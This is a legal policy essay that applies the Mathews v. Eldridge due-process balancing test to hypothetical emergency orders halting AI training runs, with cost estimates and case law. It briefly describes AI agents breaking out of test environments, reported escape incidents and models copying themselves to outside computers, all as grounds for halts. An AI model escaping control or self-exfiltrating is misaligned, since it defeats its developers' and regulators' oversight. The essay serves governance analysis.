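# Applying the Mathews v. Eldridge Balancing Test to Emergency Halts of AI Training

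## The three-factor test and the order it is applied to

Procedural due process is the American constitutional rule that government must give fair procedure, normally notice and a hearing, when it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment applies the rule to the federal government and the Fourteenth applies it to the states. Neither amendment specifies what the procedure must include or whether it must come before the government acts. For fifty years courts have settled such questions mostly with a test from Justice Lewis Powell's 1976 opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Under this test, a court decides how much procedure the government must provide, and when, by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the value of added procedure, and the government's interest.

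The same test would govern an emergency order that stops a company from training a powerful AI model before the company has had a chance to object. California's governor and two members of Congress proposed powers of that kind in 2026. Anyone who drafts such a power or challenges one in court will have to apply the three factors to facts very different from those of a benefits case, weighing losses of millions of dollars a day against a danger that few people can assess.

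### The case of George Eldridge

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in June 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. Doctors later found that he also had diabetes. In March 1972, the state agency that monitored recipients for the federal government sent him a questionnaire. He answered that his condition had not improved and named his doctors. After collecting reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended in May. It said that his diabetes was under control, his back did not severely restrict him, and his emotional problems no longer ruled out all work. It also offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had all the proof it needed. The agency kept to its conclusion,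 the Social Security Administration accepted it, and the payments stopped after July.

Eldridge had no right to a full oral hearing before his benefits were cut off. He could have had one afterwards, once the agency had reconsidered his file, but decisions after such hearings came more than a year after the cutoff. If he had won, the government would have paid him everything it had withheld. He skipped these steps and sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing before the cutoff.

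He relied on a single precedent, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents had lost their welfare payments or were about to, and they could get a full hearing only after the cutoff. The Court held, five to three, that the hearing had to come first. It also required timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to confront hostile witnesses and to present evidence and argument orally, a lawyer if the recipient retained one, an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and a statement of reasons. Lawyers call such a proceeding an evidentiary hearing. The Court required this much because a mistaken cutoff could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

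Two lower courts thought Eldridge's case was the same. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two and held that the written procedure he had received was enough. Powell first considered how much recipients need the benefits. Welfare goes only to the poor, whereas disability benefits go to disabled workers whatever their income. A worker who loses disability benefits may still have savings, a spouse's wages or private insurance, and can turn to other public assistance if he has none of these. Powell conceded that the hardship could be significant, since people too disabled to work are unlikely to find a temporary job and the review was slow.

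Powell then considered the kind of question the agency had to answer. A face-to-face hearing helps in welfare cases because eligibility often depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. Whether a man's back lets him work depends mostly on medical reports, X-rays and laboratory tests, which can be reviewed on paper. Eldridge could also have seen his whole file and answered it point by point. Finally, Powell considered the cost to the public of holding many more hearings and of paying benefits in the meantime to people who turned out to be ineligible. That money, he remarked, might in the end "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

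The parties also disputed the error rates. Depending on the method of counting, the reversal rate ranged from 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3 percent overall. Powell thought such figures relevant but gave them little weight, because claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal, and a reversal based on new evidence is little evidence that the first decision was careless.

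Justice William Brennan, who had written the Goldberg opinion, dissented with Justice Thurgood Marshall. He called the majority's claim of limited hardship speculative and pointed out that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home, creditors had repossessed the furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. This did not persuade the majority, because Powell was reasoning about disabled workers in general. He wrote that procedural rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That reasoning suited a program that paid about 3.7 million people in fiscal 1974, but it fits less easily where a government might issue a handful of orders in a decade, each to a different company and on different facts.

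### The three factors

Powell drew the factors from the Court's earlier decisions. The first is "the private interest that will be affected by the official action". A court measures how much the person stands to lose, and for how long. Eldridge would have recovered his back pay if he had won, so he stood to lose the use of the money while he waited. Powell counted the length of that wait as part of the injury.

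The second factor has two parts. The first is "the risk of an erroneous deprivation of such interest through the procedures used", meaning how likely the existing procedure is to take something from a person who should have kept it. The second is "the probable value, if any, of additional or substitute procedural safeguards". A court has to estimate both, because officials may make many mistakes that no hearing would catch, in which case a hearing has little value under this factor. When the government stops an AI training run, an erroneous deprivation is a halt that officials would not have ordered had they known the facts.

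The third factor is "the Government's interest, including the function involved", which includes the "fiscal and administrative burdens" of the extra procedure. Those burdens were nearly all financial in Eldridge's case, but in an emergency the greater concern is the harm that could occur while the government delays action to hear the other side.

Powell's opinion does not assign weights to the three factors. He described something close to a cost-benefit comparison, in which the cost of one more safeguard may at some point exceed its benefit to the individual and to society, which gains assurance that the action is just. He added that financial cost alone is not decisive. He also told courts to give "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of the officials Congress has put in charge of a social welfare program when they believe their procedures are fair. A developer challenging a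 halt would have reason to oppose extending that deference to a new agency with no track record.

The test applies only if the government's act affects a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a protected property interest requires a legitimate claim of entitlement. Corporations count as persons for this purpose, and the example that follows assumes the developer holds a protected interest.

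### Hearing first, and the exception for emergencies

The government normally hears a person before it takes something away. Powell restated the settled rule that "some form of hearing" must precede any final loss of property, and he described the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and an opportunity to meet it. The amount of process required before the loss varies widely. Among the decisions he surveyed, only Goldberg required anything close to a trial.

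*Bell v. Burson* (1971) shows that a limited procedure before the government acts can satisfy due process. Georgia suspended the license of any uninsured driver involved in an accident unless the driver posted security for the possible damages. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give the driver a forum, but only to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), the Court upheld a procedure that gave federal employees notice, a copy of the charge, time to answer in writing and an opportunity to appear in person before dismissal, and an evidentiary hearing afterward.

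The process required before an order takes effect is usually just notice and some chance to reply. The hearing held once the order is in force is more thorough. Powell called it the "ordinary principle" that something less than an evidentiary hearing suffices before the government acts. A developer who demanded a hearing before a halt order took effect would therefore typically be asking only for a letter, a summary of the evidence and a day or two to answer.

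A person who claims a right to be heard beforehand is claiming that a later hearing could not give full relief. Eldridge got his constitutional claim into court because he had at least a plausible argument that a wrongful cutoff would hurt him, as a sick man who depended on the benefits, in ways that back pay would not repair.

Lawyers use "exigency" for a need to act so quickly that the government may postpone prior process, sometimes even a letter. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal challenges that US regulation of AI might meet, lists the classic examples: the seizure of diseased food in a 1908 Chicago case, the wartime seizure of an enemy's property, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1921, and the collection of taxes in a 1931 decision. It groups all of these under imminent danger to the public. That label does not quite fit the tax case, since a late payment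 endangers nobody. A better description is that delay could have defeated the purpose of acting in each case, because food gets sold and eaten and assets move.

Mark and Scher reason that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than diseased food, so courts would probably let the government withdraw a model's license first and hear the developer in full afterwards. This seems right for a true emergency, but the argument also depends on urgency, because a grave danger that is three months away leaves ample time to write to the developer and get a reply. Their closing advice is stricter than their comparison with food, since it says a court may accept action before notice only if there is evidence of an impending emergency.

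The government must then show what judges call a particularized need, which is a reason specific to the case why notice could not come first. An official's testimony that the model was copying itself to outside computers at the time of the order would probably be enough, but testimony that advanced AI is dangerous in general would not.

### Training runs and halt orders

The kind of AI model that powers a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that sets them. Many thousands of specialized chips work in parallel to run the model on a batch of data, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust every parameter slightly to narrow the gap, and repeat.

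Hardware fails often at this scale, so developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. A developer who stops a run can resume from the latest checkpoint and lose only the computation done since. Each checkpoint is also a working model that engineers can load, give tools and test while the main run continues, so a model can alarm someone long before its training ends.

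A halt order is a binding government order to stop or pause a training run, effective immediately. It triggers the right to a hearing because it singles out one developer based on facts about that developer. A pause that bound the whole industry would probably not trigger that right. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an option in which the government would require frontier companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Courts would probably treat such a rule as legislation, and since *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) they have not required individual hearings before the government adopts a general rule.

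A halt order also depends on the developer's own staff to carry it out, whereas cutting the electricity is a different and harder step. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut its power. They studied models already in use, which can run at many sites. Training needs far more computing power than running a finished model, so the possible sites are fewer, larger and easier to find, and an official normally knows whom to serve with the order.

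As of early December 2026, no US statute in force appears to explicitly authorize an official to stop a training run. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 23 article on an AI governance website, counted three proposals for emergency shutdown powers, none of them enacted. The most prominent is California Governor Gavin Newsom's plan, which would let the state order the immediate shutdown of dangerous AI models in an emergency and require independent safety testing at every stage, including training, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the congressional counterpart,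 a House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, in July.

Older, more general laws might be read to cover a halt. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* finds powers in the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilization, that the executive branch could use to regulate the creation of AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on that act, but only to require developers to report on their training. The Commerce Department went further in June 2026 with an export-control directive, but according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the directive cut off access to two finished models and did not restrict training.

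Opinions differ on whether this is enough. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, although it says some of its proposals may need Congress to act. Mark and Scher, who wrote about licensing a year earlier, found that no agency had the authority and that Congress would have to grant it. It looks safer to assume that a halt order also needs a new statute, because a court that found no statutory authority for the order would strike it down without reaching the Mathews test. The three orders that follow assume a valid statute.

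### Orders A, B and C

In this hypothetical example, a developer plans a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips. Each chip costs $2 an hour, so the run costs 100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day, or $432 million for all 90 days. At the end of day 50, an official serves a halt order that takes effect immediately, without first giving the developer notice or a chance to respond. The developer has a checkpoint saved that day.

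The order takes one of three forms.

| | Ground for the order | Length | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | The model's agents broke out of a test environment | 7 days | The developer keeps them |
| Order B | A disputed evaluation result | 60 days | The developer keeps them |
| Order C | The same disputed evaluation result as in Order B | Indefinite | The developer must delete them |

Order A responds to a breakout that has already happened, in which AI agents escaped from a test environment. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a test environment is a sealed set of computers where engineers let it work. The example is plausible, since Newsom's announcement, according to Newsroom America, followed dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on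 outside platforms. In the example, neither side denies the breakout, but on day 50 nobody knows how the agents got out or whether they left anything running elsewhere. The order's seven days are meant to give time to find out.

Order B is based on an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and not on an event outside the laboratory. Officials read the result, which came from a checkpoint of the training run, as a sign of a dangerous ability. The developer thinks the test was faulty or the officials misread the score. The 60-day pause is longer than the 40 days of training that remained.

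Order C rests on the same evidence as Order B, and the developer has the same response to it. Any difference in the process due must therefore come from what each order takes from the developer and what the government gains by taking it. Under Order B, the developer can resume from the day-50 checkpoint as soon as an official lifts the pause, whereas under Order C it would have to start again from day one, if the government ever allowed it to train at all.

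## The developer's interest in an uninterrupted training run

The U.S. Supreme Court defined Eldridge's only interest as the "uninterrupted receipt" of his income until the agency reached a final decision. A developer under Order A or Order B is in much the same position, since it stands to lose the time between the order and the decision that lifts it. Under Order C, the developer also loses the model it was training, because the order requires deleting the checkpoints.

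Powell judged the private interest by how much people in Eldridge's position could lose, how long the loss could last, and what other means of support they had. A court can estimate all of this for a training run, much of it in dollars.

### Why a well-funded company starts low

Powell considered disabled workers less needy than the welfare recipients in Goldberg because they might have something to fall back on, although it was often very little. Figures submitted to the Court showed that the median disabled worker's family had an income of $2,836 in 1965, and $940 in cash, stocks and bonds. He still held that such a family could wait for its evidentiary hearing.

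A leading AI company has far more money to draw on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 before selling shares to the public, and they are a good guide to a frontier developer's finances. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), which is about $185 million a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand. A seven-day halt that cost $33.6 million would equal less than five hours of its revenue.

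The same halt can threaten a smaller company's survival. Suppose the developer in the running example had raised $600 million to cover all its expenses and spent $240 million on the first 50 days of training. Paying for idle chips during a 60-day pause would take another $288 million. That would leave $72 million, but the remaining 40 days of training would cost $192 million. The company would still have its checkpoint but could not afford to finish training. This is about as close as a company can come to the welfare recipient's position, and a developer that can show it from its bank statements has a much stronger claim than Anthropic would.

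Fixed costs can also strengthen the developer's claim. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. A developer in that position cannot cut its costs quickly when revenue falls. But it owes the money whether or not an official halts a training run, so it may count only the revenue it loses because of the halt.

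Powell reasoned about disabled workers as a class, but the companies that train frontier models range from trillion-dollar firms to startups funded by a single round of investment. A court could therefore reasonably consider the finances of the particular company before it. Even a rich company has some interest in an uninterrupted run, and that interest only has to be strong enough to justify notice and a chance to reply, not the full hearing that Eldridge wanted.

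### The cost in chip time

In the running example, the training run costs $4.8 million a day. If the chips stand idle for the whole order, the developer loses 7 × $4.8 million = $33.6 million under Order A and 60 × $4.8 million = $288 million under Order B. Order C destroys the product of the first 50 days of training, which cost 50 × $4.8 million = $240 million.

The figures for Orders A and B are upper limits, because a developer can give the chips other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the economics of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. This estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that a large developer has plenty of other work for any chips that become free.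 The developer can also use them to serve customers, which earns money if there is demand. Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from customers paying for the data its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

The direct cost of a pause is therefore

days stopped × $4.8 million × (1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of the chips' value that the developer recovers by using them for something else. In the table, the chips recover nothing, half or three-quarters of their value.

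| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, 7 days | $33.6 million | $16.8 million | $8.4 million |
| Order B, 60 days | $288 million | $144 million | $72 million |
| Order C, work destroyed | $240 million | $240 million | $240 million |

Redeploying the chips does not reduce the loss in the last row, because the developer has already spent that money. Any idle time under Order C adds to that loss. Order B therefore looks more expensive than Order C if the chips stand idle, but it is much cheaper if the developer uses them for other work.

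The share *s* should stay below 1 because the developer chose the training run over those other jobs and presumably thought it worth more. Moving work onto a cluster also takes time, which uses up a larger fraction of a seven-day halt than of a 60-day one. The best evidence is the cluster's scheduling logs, which record what each group of chips was doing hour by hour. The developer holds these logs, so a court has reason to be skeptical of a claim for idle chips made without them.

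The rate of $2 an hour is on the low side. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, against a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 for the newer B200 in late November. At the H100's transaction price, the example run would cost about $6.6 million a day, and Order A would cost up to $46 million. A developer that signed a long lease when prices were lower would pay less than someone renting today.

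The price a court should use depends on the loss. For idle chips, it should use the price the developer actually pays. For deleted work, it should use what repeating the work would cost now, which at $2.74 comes to about $329 million instead of $240 million. Using the B200's price would also require lowering the number of hours, because a faster chip needs fewer hours for the same job.

The example run's total of $432 million is in line with the cost of real runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. Anthropic's whole computing bill came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The example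 run would take up about a tenth of that daily amount.

### Proving the other losses

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent on them, but they lose value while idle. Epoch AI's study of training costs adds the hardware's depreciation over the run to the cost of the energy used. The same method works for a halt, with a deduction for the electricity that idle chips do not use. Rent already covers the owner's depreciation, so a developer may claim either rent or depreciation for a given chip, but not both.

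Chips probably lose little value during a short halt. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked advertised rents from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 2 percent a month. These figures are rough because the set of listings changes from month to month, but they suggest that 60 days of aging would lower the rental value of the oldest chips by about 4 percent and cause no visible loss for the 2020 to 2023 chips. A developer who claims a larger loss should produce resale or rental quotes from before and after the halt.

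The developer's largest loss may be falling behind competitors, which is also the hardest to prove. To prove it, the developer would need a release plan dated before the halt order, evidence of what rivals were about to release, and evidence of customers or contracts it lost during the delay. Forecasts written for the lawsuit are much weaker evidence.

The closest real case is the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from June 12 to July 1. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the directive. The central forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The low end of the range for its market value dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government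 backed down. In November, Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

This is some evidence that a rich company can absorb an interruption of a few weeks, but it is weaker evidence about Order B. Anthropic had other models to sell in June, and FutureSearch thought the company's fastest-growing product was safe because it ran on those models. Halting a training run delays the next model, and the effect on revenue might not appear until months later.

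Broken contracts are easier to prove, because the developer can produce the contract, the customer's termination letter and the bill for any penalty. But there may be few of them, since a half-trained model normally has no customers yet and many commercial contracts excuse a failure to perform caused by a government order. If customers are free to leave at any time, their departure breaks no contract, and the developer has to prove lost future sales instead.

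Computing leases are the more likely source of contract losses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a SpaceX filing that records a cloud agreement with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Such payments normally continue while a run is paused. But they are also the cost of the idle chips, so a developer that lists both counts the same loss twice.

A developer's interest in its reputation is real but weak on its own. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process. A halt order also takes something else from the developer, so a court can count the stigma along with that loss. Anthropic told investors that government restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*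 (2026). It was referring to both the June directive and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, over which it claimed losses in *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

Companies write such warnings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to mention everything that might go wrong. Canceled orders, failed hires or worse terms from lenders would be better proof. The damage to the developer's reputation also depends on the stated reason for the order. Order A rests on a breakout that the developer admits, so much of the damage would have happened without any order. With Orders B and C, the public learns that officials consider the model dangerous, based on a result that may be wrong.

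### What a checkpoint can restore

Developers already rely on checkpoints to recover from failures. LLM Inference Anatomy's *Cost Stack*, an undated web page on the economics of AI computing, lists 419 failures in the training of Meta's Llama 3 model. A checkpoint suited to recovery holds the model's parameters, the training algorithm's internal state and a record of how much of the data the model has seen. If the developer saves one every three hours, a sudden stop loses at most three hours of work, which in the example is 100,000 × 3 × $2 = $600,000. The loss is even smaller if the order lets the engineers save a fresh checkpoint first, as the example assumes.

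A pause is largely reversible because no work has to be repeated. Once the official lifts Order B, training resumes from where it stopped on day 50 and needs 40 more days, so the run ends on day 150 instead of day 90.

If the developer had deleted its checkpoints under Order C and then won its case on the same day, it would have to start over and finish on day 200. It would pay the $240 million again and lose 50 days more than it lost under Order B. The second attempt might go more smoothly because some of what the developer learned would survive in the engineers' notes and code, but no later hearing could restore the deleted model. An official who wants to keep the option of deletion could order the checkpoints locked away until after the hearing, which would prevent the developer from using them and allow a mistake to be corrected.

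The delay differs from the work because no court can give the 60 days back. How much this matters depends on what happens during that time. A week's delay in a 90-day run is probably within what developers already plan for. During a two-month delay, a rival might release a model and sign up the customers the developer hoped to win. The damage would be greatest where the order binds one company and its rivals keep training.

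The lease on the chips may also run out. If it ended on day 100 in the example, the developer could restore its checkpoint on day 110 and have nowhere to run it. Replacing the cluster could take months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported earlier in 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The shortage lowers the direct cost of a pause by making idle chips easier to rent out, but it also makes losing the lease more harmful. A developer making this argument should show the lease and its attempts to extend it.

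As in Eldridge's case, the relevant length of a halt is the time until someone can correct a mistake, which may be shorter than the period written in the order. If a reviewer could overturn Order B after ten days, a mistaken halt would cost the developer at most $48 million in chip time instead of $288 million.

### Whether the government would pay for a mistake

Eldridge's interest was limited to avoiding a delay in his benefits because he would receive back pay if he won. Powell compared him with workers whose employers had withheld wages to pay the workers' creditors, noting in a footnote that the comparison assumes such workers can later recover their money. A developer whose training run was halted probably could not recover its money from the federal government.

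A developer may be unable to recover the money it loses during a halt because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the government for money unless it has agreed to be sued. In the Administrative Procedure Act, Congress agreed to suits that ask a court to set aside unlawful agency action, but only for "relief other than money damages". A judge could therefore cancel the halt order and still have no power to make the government pay for the days it was in force.

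The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for money against the government when a federal employee's wrongful act would make a private person liable. It exempts discretionary functions, meaning decisions that involve an official's judgment about public policy, even if the official abused that judgment. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the owner of a failed savings bank sought $100 million from the government, alleging that federal regulators had supervised it negligently. The Supreme Court held that the exemption covered even the regulators' day-to-day involvement in running the bank. Deciding that a test score is alarming enough to stop a training run looks at least as discretionary.

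The government's immunity from damages has one gap. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a family alleged that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving the test data that the rules required. The Court allowed the claim to proceed because an official has no discretion to ignore a specific instruction. If a halt statute told officials to repeat a disputed evaluation before issuing Order B and they skipped that step, the developer could rely on *Berkovitz*. It would still need to show that state law recognizes a comparable wrong, and the Federal Tort Claims Act separately bars claims for interference with contract rights.

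The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A developer would find it difficult to win such a claim over a pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. Deleting checkpoints looks more like a taking, but the Court has also refused compensation for emergency destruction. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up before Japanese troops could capture them. A developer that brings a takings claim also has to accept that the official had authority to act, which it may not want to concede if it is fighting the order.

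A state order would raise similar problems. The Eleventh Amendment bars most suits for money against a state in federal court, and California law protects state employees from liability for discretionary decisions.

A developer that can never recover its money has a better argument than Eldridge did that a later hearing could not give full relief, and this should add weight to its side. Judges reason similarly when they decide whether to suspend a government order during a lawsuit. Several federal appeals courts treat a financial loss as irreparable if immunity would prevent the plaintiff from recovering it. Trial judges in Washington, D.C., have often also required that the loss be serious for the company. That seems the better rule for halts, because otherwise an unrecoverable loss of $8.4 million would count as much for Anthropic as for a startup that needed the money to survive.

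Legislators could change this part of the calculation by promising compensation for mistaken stops. Under Order A, the government would owe at most $33.6 million in chip time, and less if the developer had to subtract what the chips earned elsewhere. The developer would then be much closer to Eldridge's position, with a weaker claim to a hearing before the order took effect. Compensation would weaken that claim less under Order C, because it could not restore the 50 lost days.

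### Mistakes in counting the loss

The developer's interest is the loss that the halt order would cause, not the value of the whole company. Order B's ceiling of $288 million is about one five-thousandth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value, and Anthropic would keep its existing models, customers and cash. A fall in the share price after the order would mostly reflect the market's estimate of the same delay and lost sales, so it should not be counted as a separate loss. It would also reflect investors' fear of future orders, which a hearing on this order would not remove.

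A developer that claims both the money spent on a deleted model and the profits expected from it counts part of its loss twice, because those profits would first have had to repay the spending. Replacement cost plus proven loss from the delay is the safer measure.

Finally, customers' losses, even serious ones, are not part of the developer's interest. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" who use them to find flaws in software.

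The Supreme Court distinguished direct from indirect effects of government action in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980). The government had withdrawn a nursing home's approval to receive federal payments, and the residents, who might have to move, demanded their own hearing. The Court held that they had no right to one because the decision was directed at the home and affected them only indirectly. A developer can count the fees that its customers stop paying, but the customers' own losses belong with the public interest. That interest also includes the "other societal costs" of a procedure, which Justice Powell placed there in *Mathews*, and the interests of the people whom a halt might protect.

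## The risk that a stop is ordered by mistake

Under the Mathews test, the size of the developer's loss matters only because officials may halt the wrong training run. If every halt order were correct, a hearing could not prevent any of that loss, however large. A court therefore has to estimate how often officials would halt a run by mistake.

### What counts as a mistaken stop

Under Mathews, a mistaken stop is an erroneous deprivation. It can happen even when everyone acts sensibly, for example when an official stops a harmless run because of a faulty test.

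The opposite error is a missed hazard, where a dangerous run continues because nobody noticed the danger or officials doubted the evidence. It may do far more harm, but the second Mathews factor does not cover it. That factor concerns people from whom the government takes something, and the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Due Process Clause does not generally require the government to protect people from private harm. Missed hazards count under the government's interest instead.

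An order can also be mistaken in part. If a week is enough to find out how the agents in Order A escaped, a 60-day halt on the same facts would be justified for seven days and mistaken for 53. Under Order C, officials could be right to stop the run but wrong to have the checkpoints deleted.

### One program, three error rates

Powell asked how often a procedure produces errors in the general run of cases, so the obvious evidence is a record of past mistakes. The two reversal rates in *Mathews*, 58.6 percent and 3.3 percent, show how much such a record depends on how the reversals are counted.

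The higher figure covers only people who had lost at reconsideration, the agency's second look at the file, and then appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this overstated the problem, because a test of reliability should cover everyone whose benefits the agency had denied. Among all of them, the reversal rate was 12.2 percent. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, where the median wait was only two months. Excluding them gave the government's figure of 3.3 percent.

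If the agency cut off 1,000 people, about 122 would win their benefits back at these rates, 89 at reconsideration and 33 later. Those 33 are 3.3 percent of everyone cut off. If they are also 58.6 percent of the people who appealed further, only about 56 people appealed. The reversals leave out people who deserved their benefits but gave up, and nobody knows how many there were.

A record of halt orders would raise the same problem with far fewer cases. A developer under a seven-day halt has little reason to sue, since the halt would probably end before a judge ruled, while a developer under an indefinite halt has a much stronger reason. Counting only challenged orders would therefore overstate how often officials make mistakes, but counting all orders would treat every unchallenged mistake as a correct decision. Some disputes would settle without a finding on whether the order was mistaken.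 If officials issued five orders in a decade, a single reversal would move the error rate from zero to 20 percent.

When the first halt order reaches a court, there will be no useful data on how often such orders are mistaken. The judge will instead have to ask whether the kind of evidence the officials used is usually reliable.

### Evidence that courts trust

Powell trusted the disability procedure mainly because it relied on medical reports rather than on a witness's word. Even the final question, whether a person of Eldridge's age, education and experience could do some kind of work, could be argued on paper.

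Most of the evidence for a halt order would also be technical and written down, such as a record of the commands an agent ran or its score on a test. This helps the government, but the comparison with medical reports is imperfect. Doctors share standard tests and a common understanding of what the results mean, and a doctor who examines a patient usually has no stake in the benefits decision. Neither is reliably true of people who test AI models.

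Some disputes over halts would still depend on whether a witness was credible, and reading the files would not settle them. An engineer might testify that she had authorized the activity that looked like a breakout. A former employee might claim that managers had suppressed a warning, and the managers might deny it.

Two later cases show what makes one-sided evidence good enough to act on. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's license for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The officer had to report the refusal under penalty of perjury, and both a witness to the refusal and the police chief had to sign the report. The registrar of motor vehicles then suspended the license without first hearing from the driver, who could get a hearing the same day he surrendered it.

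The Court upheld the law five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger noted that the officer had seen the events himself, was a trained observer, and could face a lawsuit for an unlawful arrest or prosecution for a false report. The registrar also checked each report and could not act on a seriously defective one. Burger wrote that due process does not require error-free decisions. When a prompt review follows, the government normally needs only "a reasonably reliable basis" for believing that the facts are as its official reports them.

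Justice Potter Stewart argued in dissent that the facts were less objective than they looked. The driver, Donald Montrym, admitted refusing the test but insisted that nobody had given him the legally required warning about the suspension. The officer reported that Montrym had been warned. Montrym knew what had happened as well as the officer did, and Stewart saw no reason to assume that the police version was accurate. An evaluator's sworn report on an AI model could hide a similar dispute. It might accurately record that a model attacked another computer but omit or misstate whether its instructions had allowed the attack.

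In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on corroboration from outside the agency that acted. State police arrested Richard Homar, a campus policeman at a Pennsylvania university, during a drug raid in August 1992 and filed a felony charge the same day. The university immediately suspended him without pay. A unanimous Court held that the university did not have to give him a hearing first, because an independent body had already found probable cause to believe that he committed a serious crime. Justice Antonin Scalia called the risk of error the most important factor in the case.

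That risk changed within a week, when the state dropped the charges on September 1. The university did not hear Homar's side until September 18. Scalia wrote that the danger of a mistake "increased substantially" once the charges were gone, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the university had waited too long. The same reasoning would apply if an outside laboratory repeated the test behind Order B and got a harmless result. Officials would then have much less reason to believe that they had stopped the right run.

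The nearest equivalent of the felony charge would be a finding by an outside laboratory that ran its own test and reached the same conclusion as the agency. A laboratory that only read another laboratory's report would add little. A testing center in the same department as the officials who issue the order is less independent of them than the state police were of Homar's university.

By these standards, Order A has a strong basis because the developer admits the breakout. Orders B and C have a weaker basis because nobody outside the dispute has confirmed the test result.

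### How each kind of evidence goes wrong

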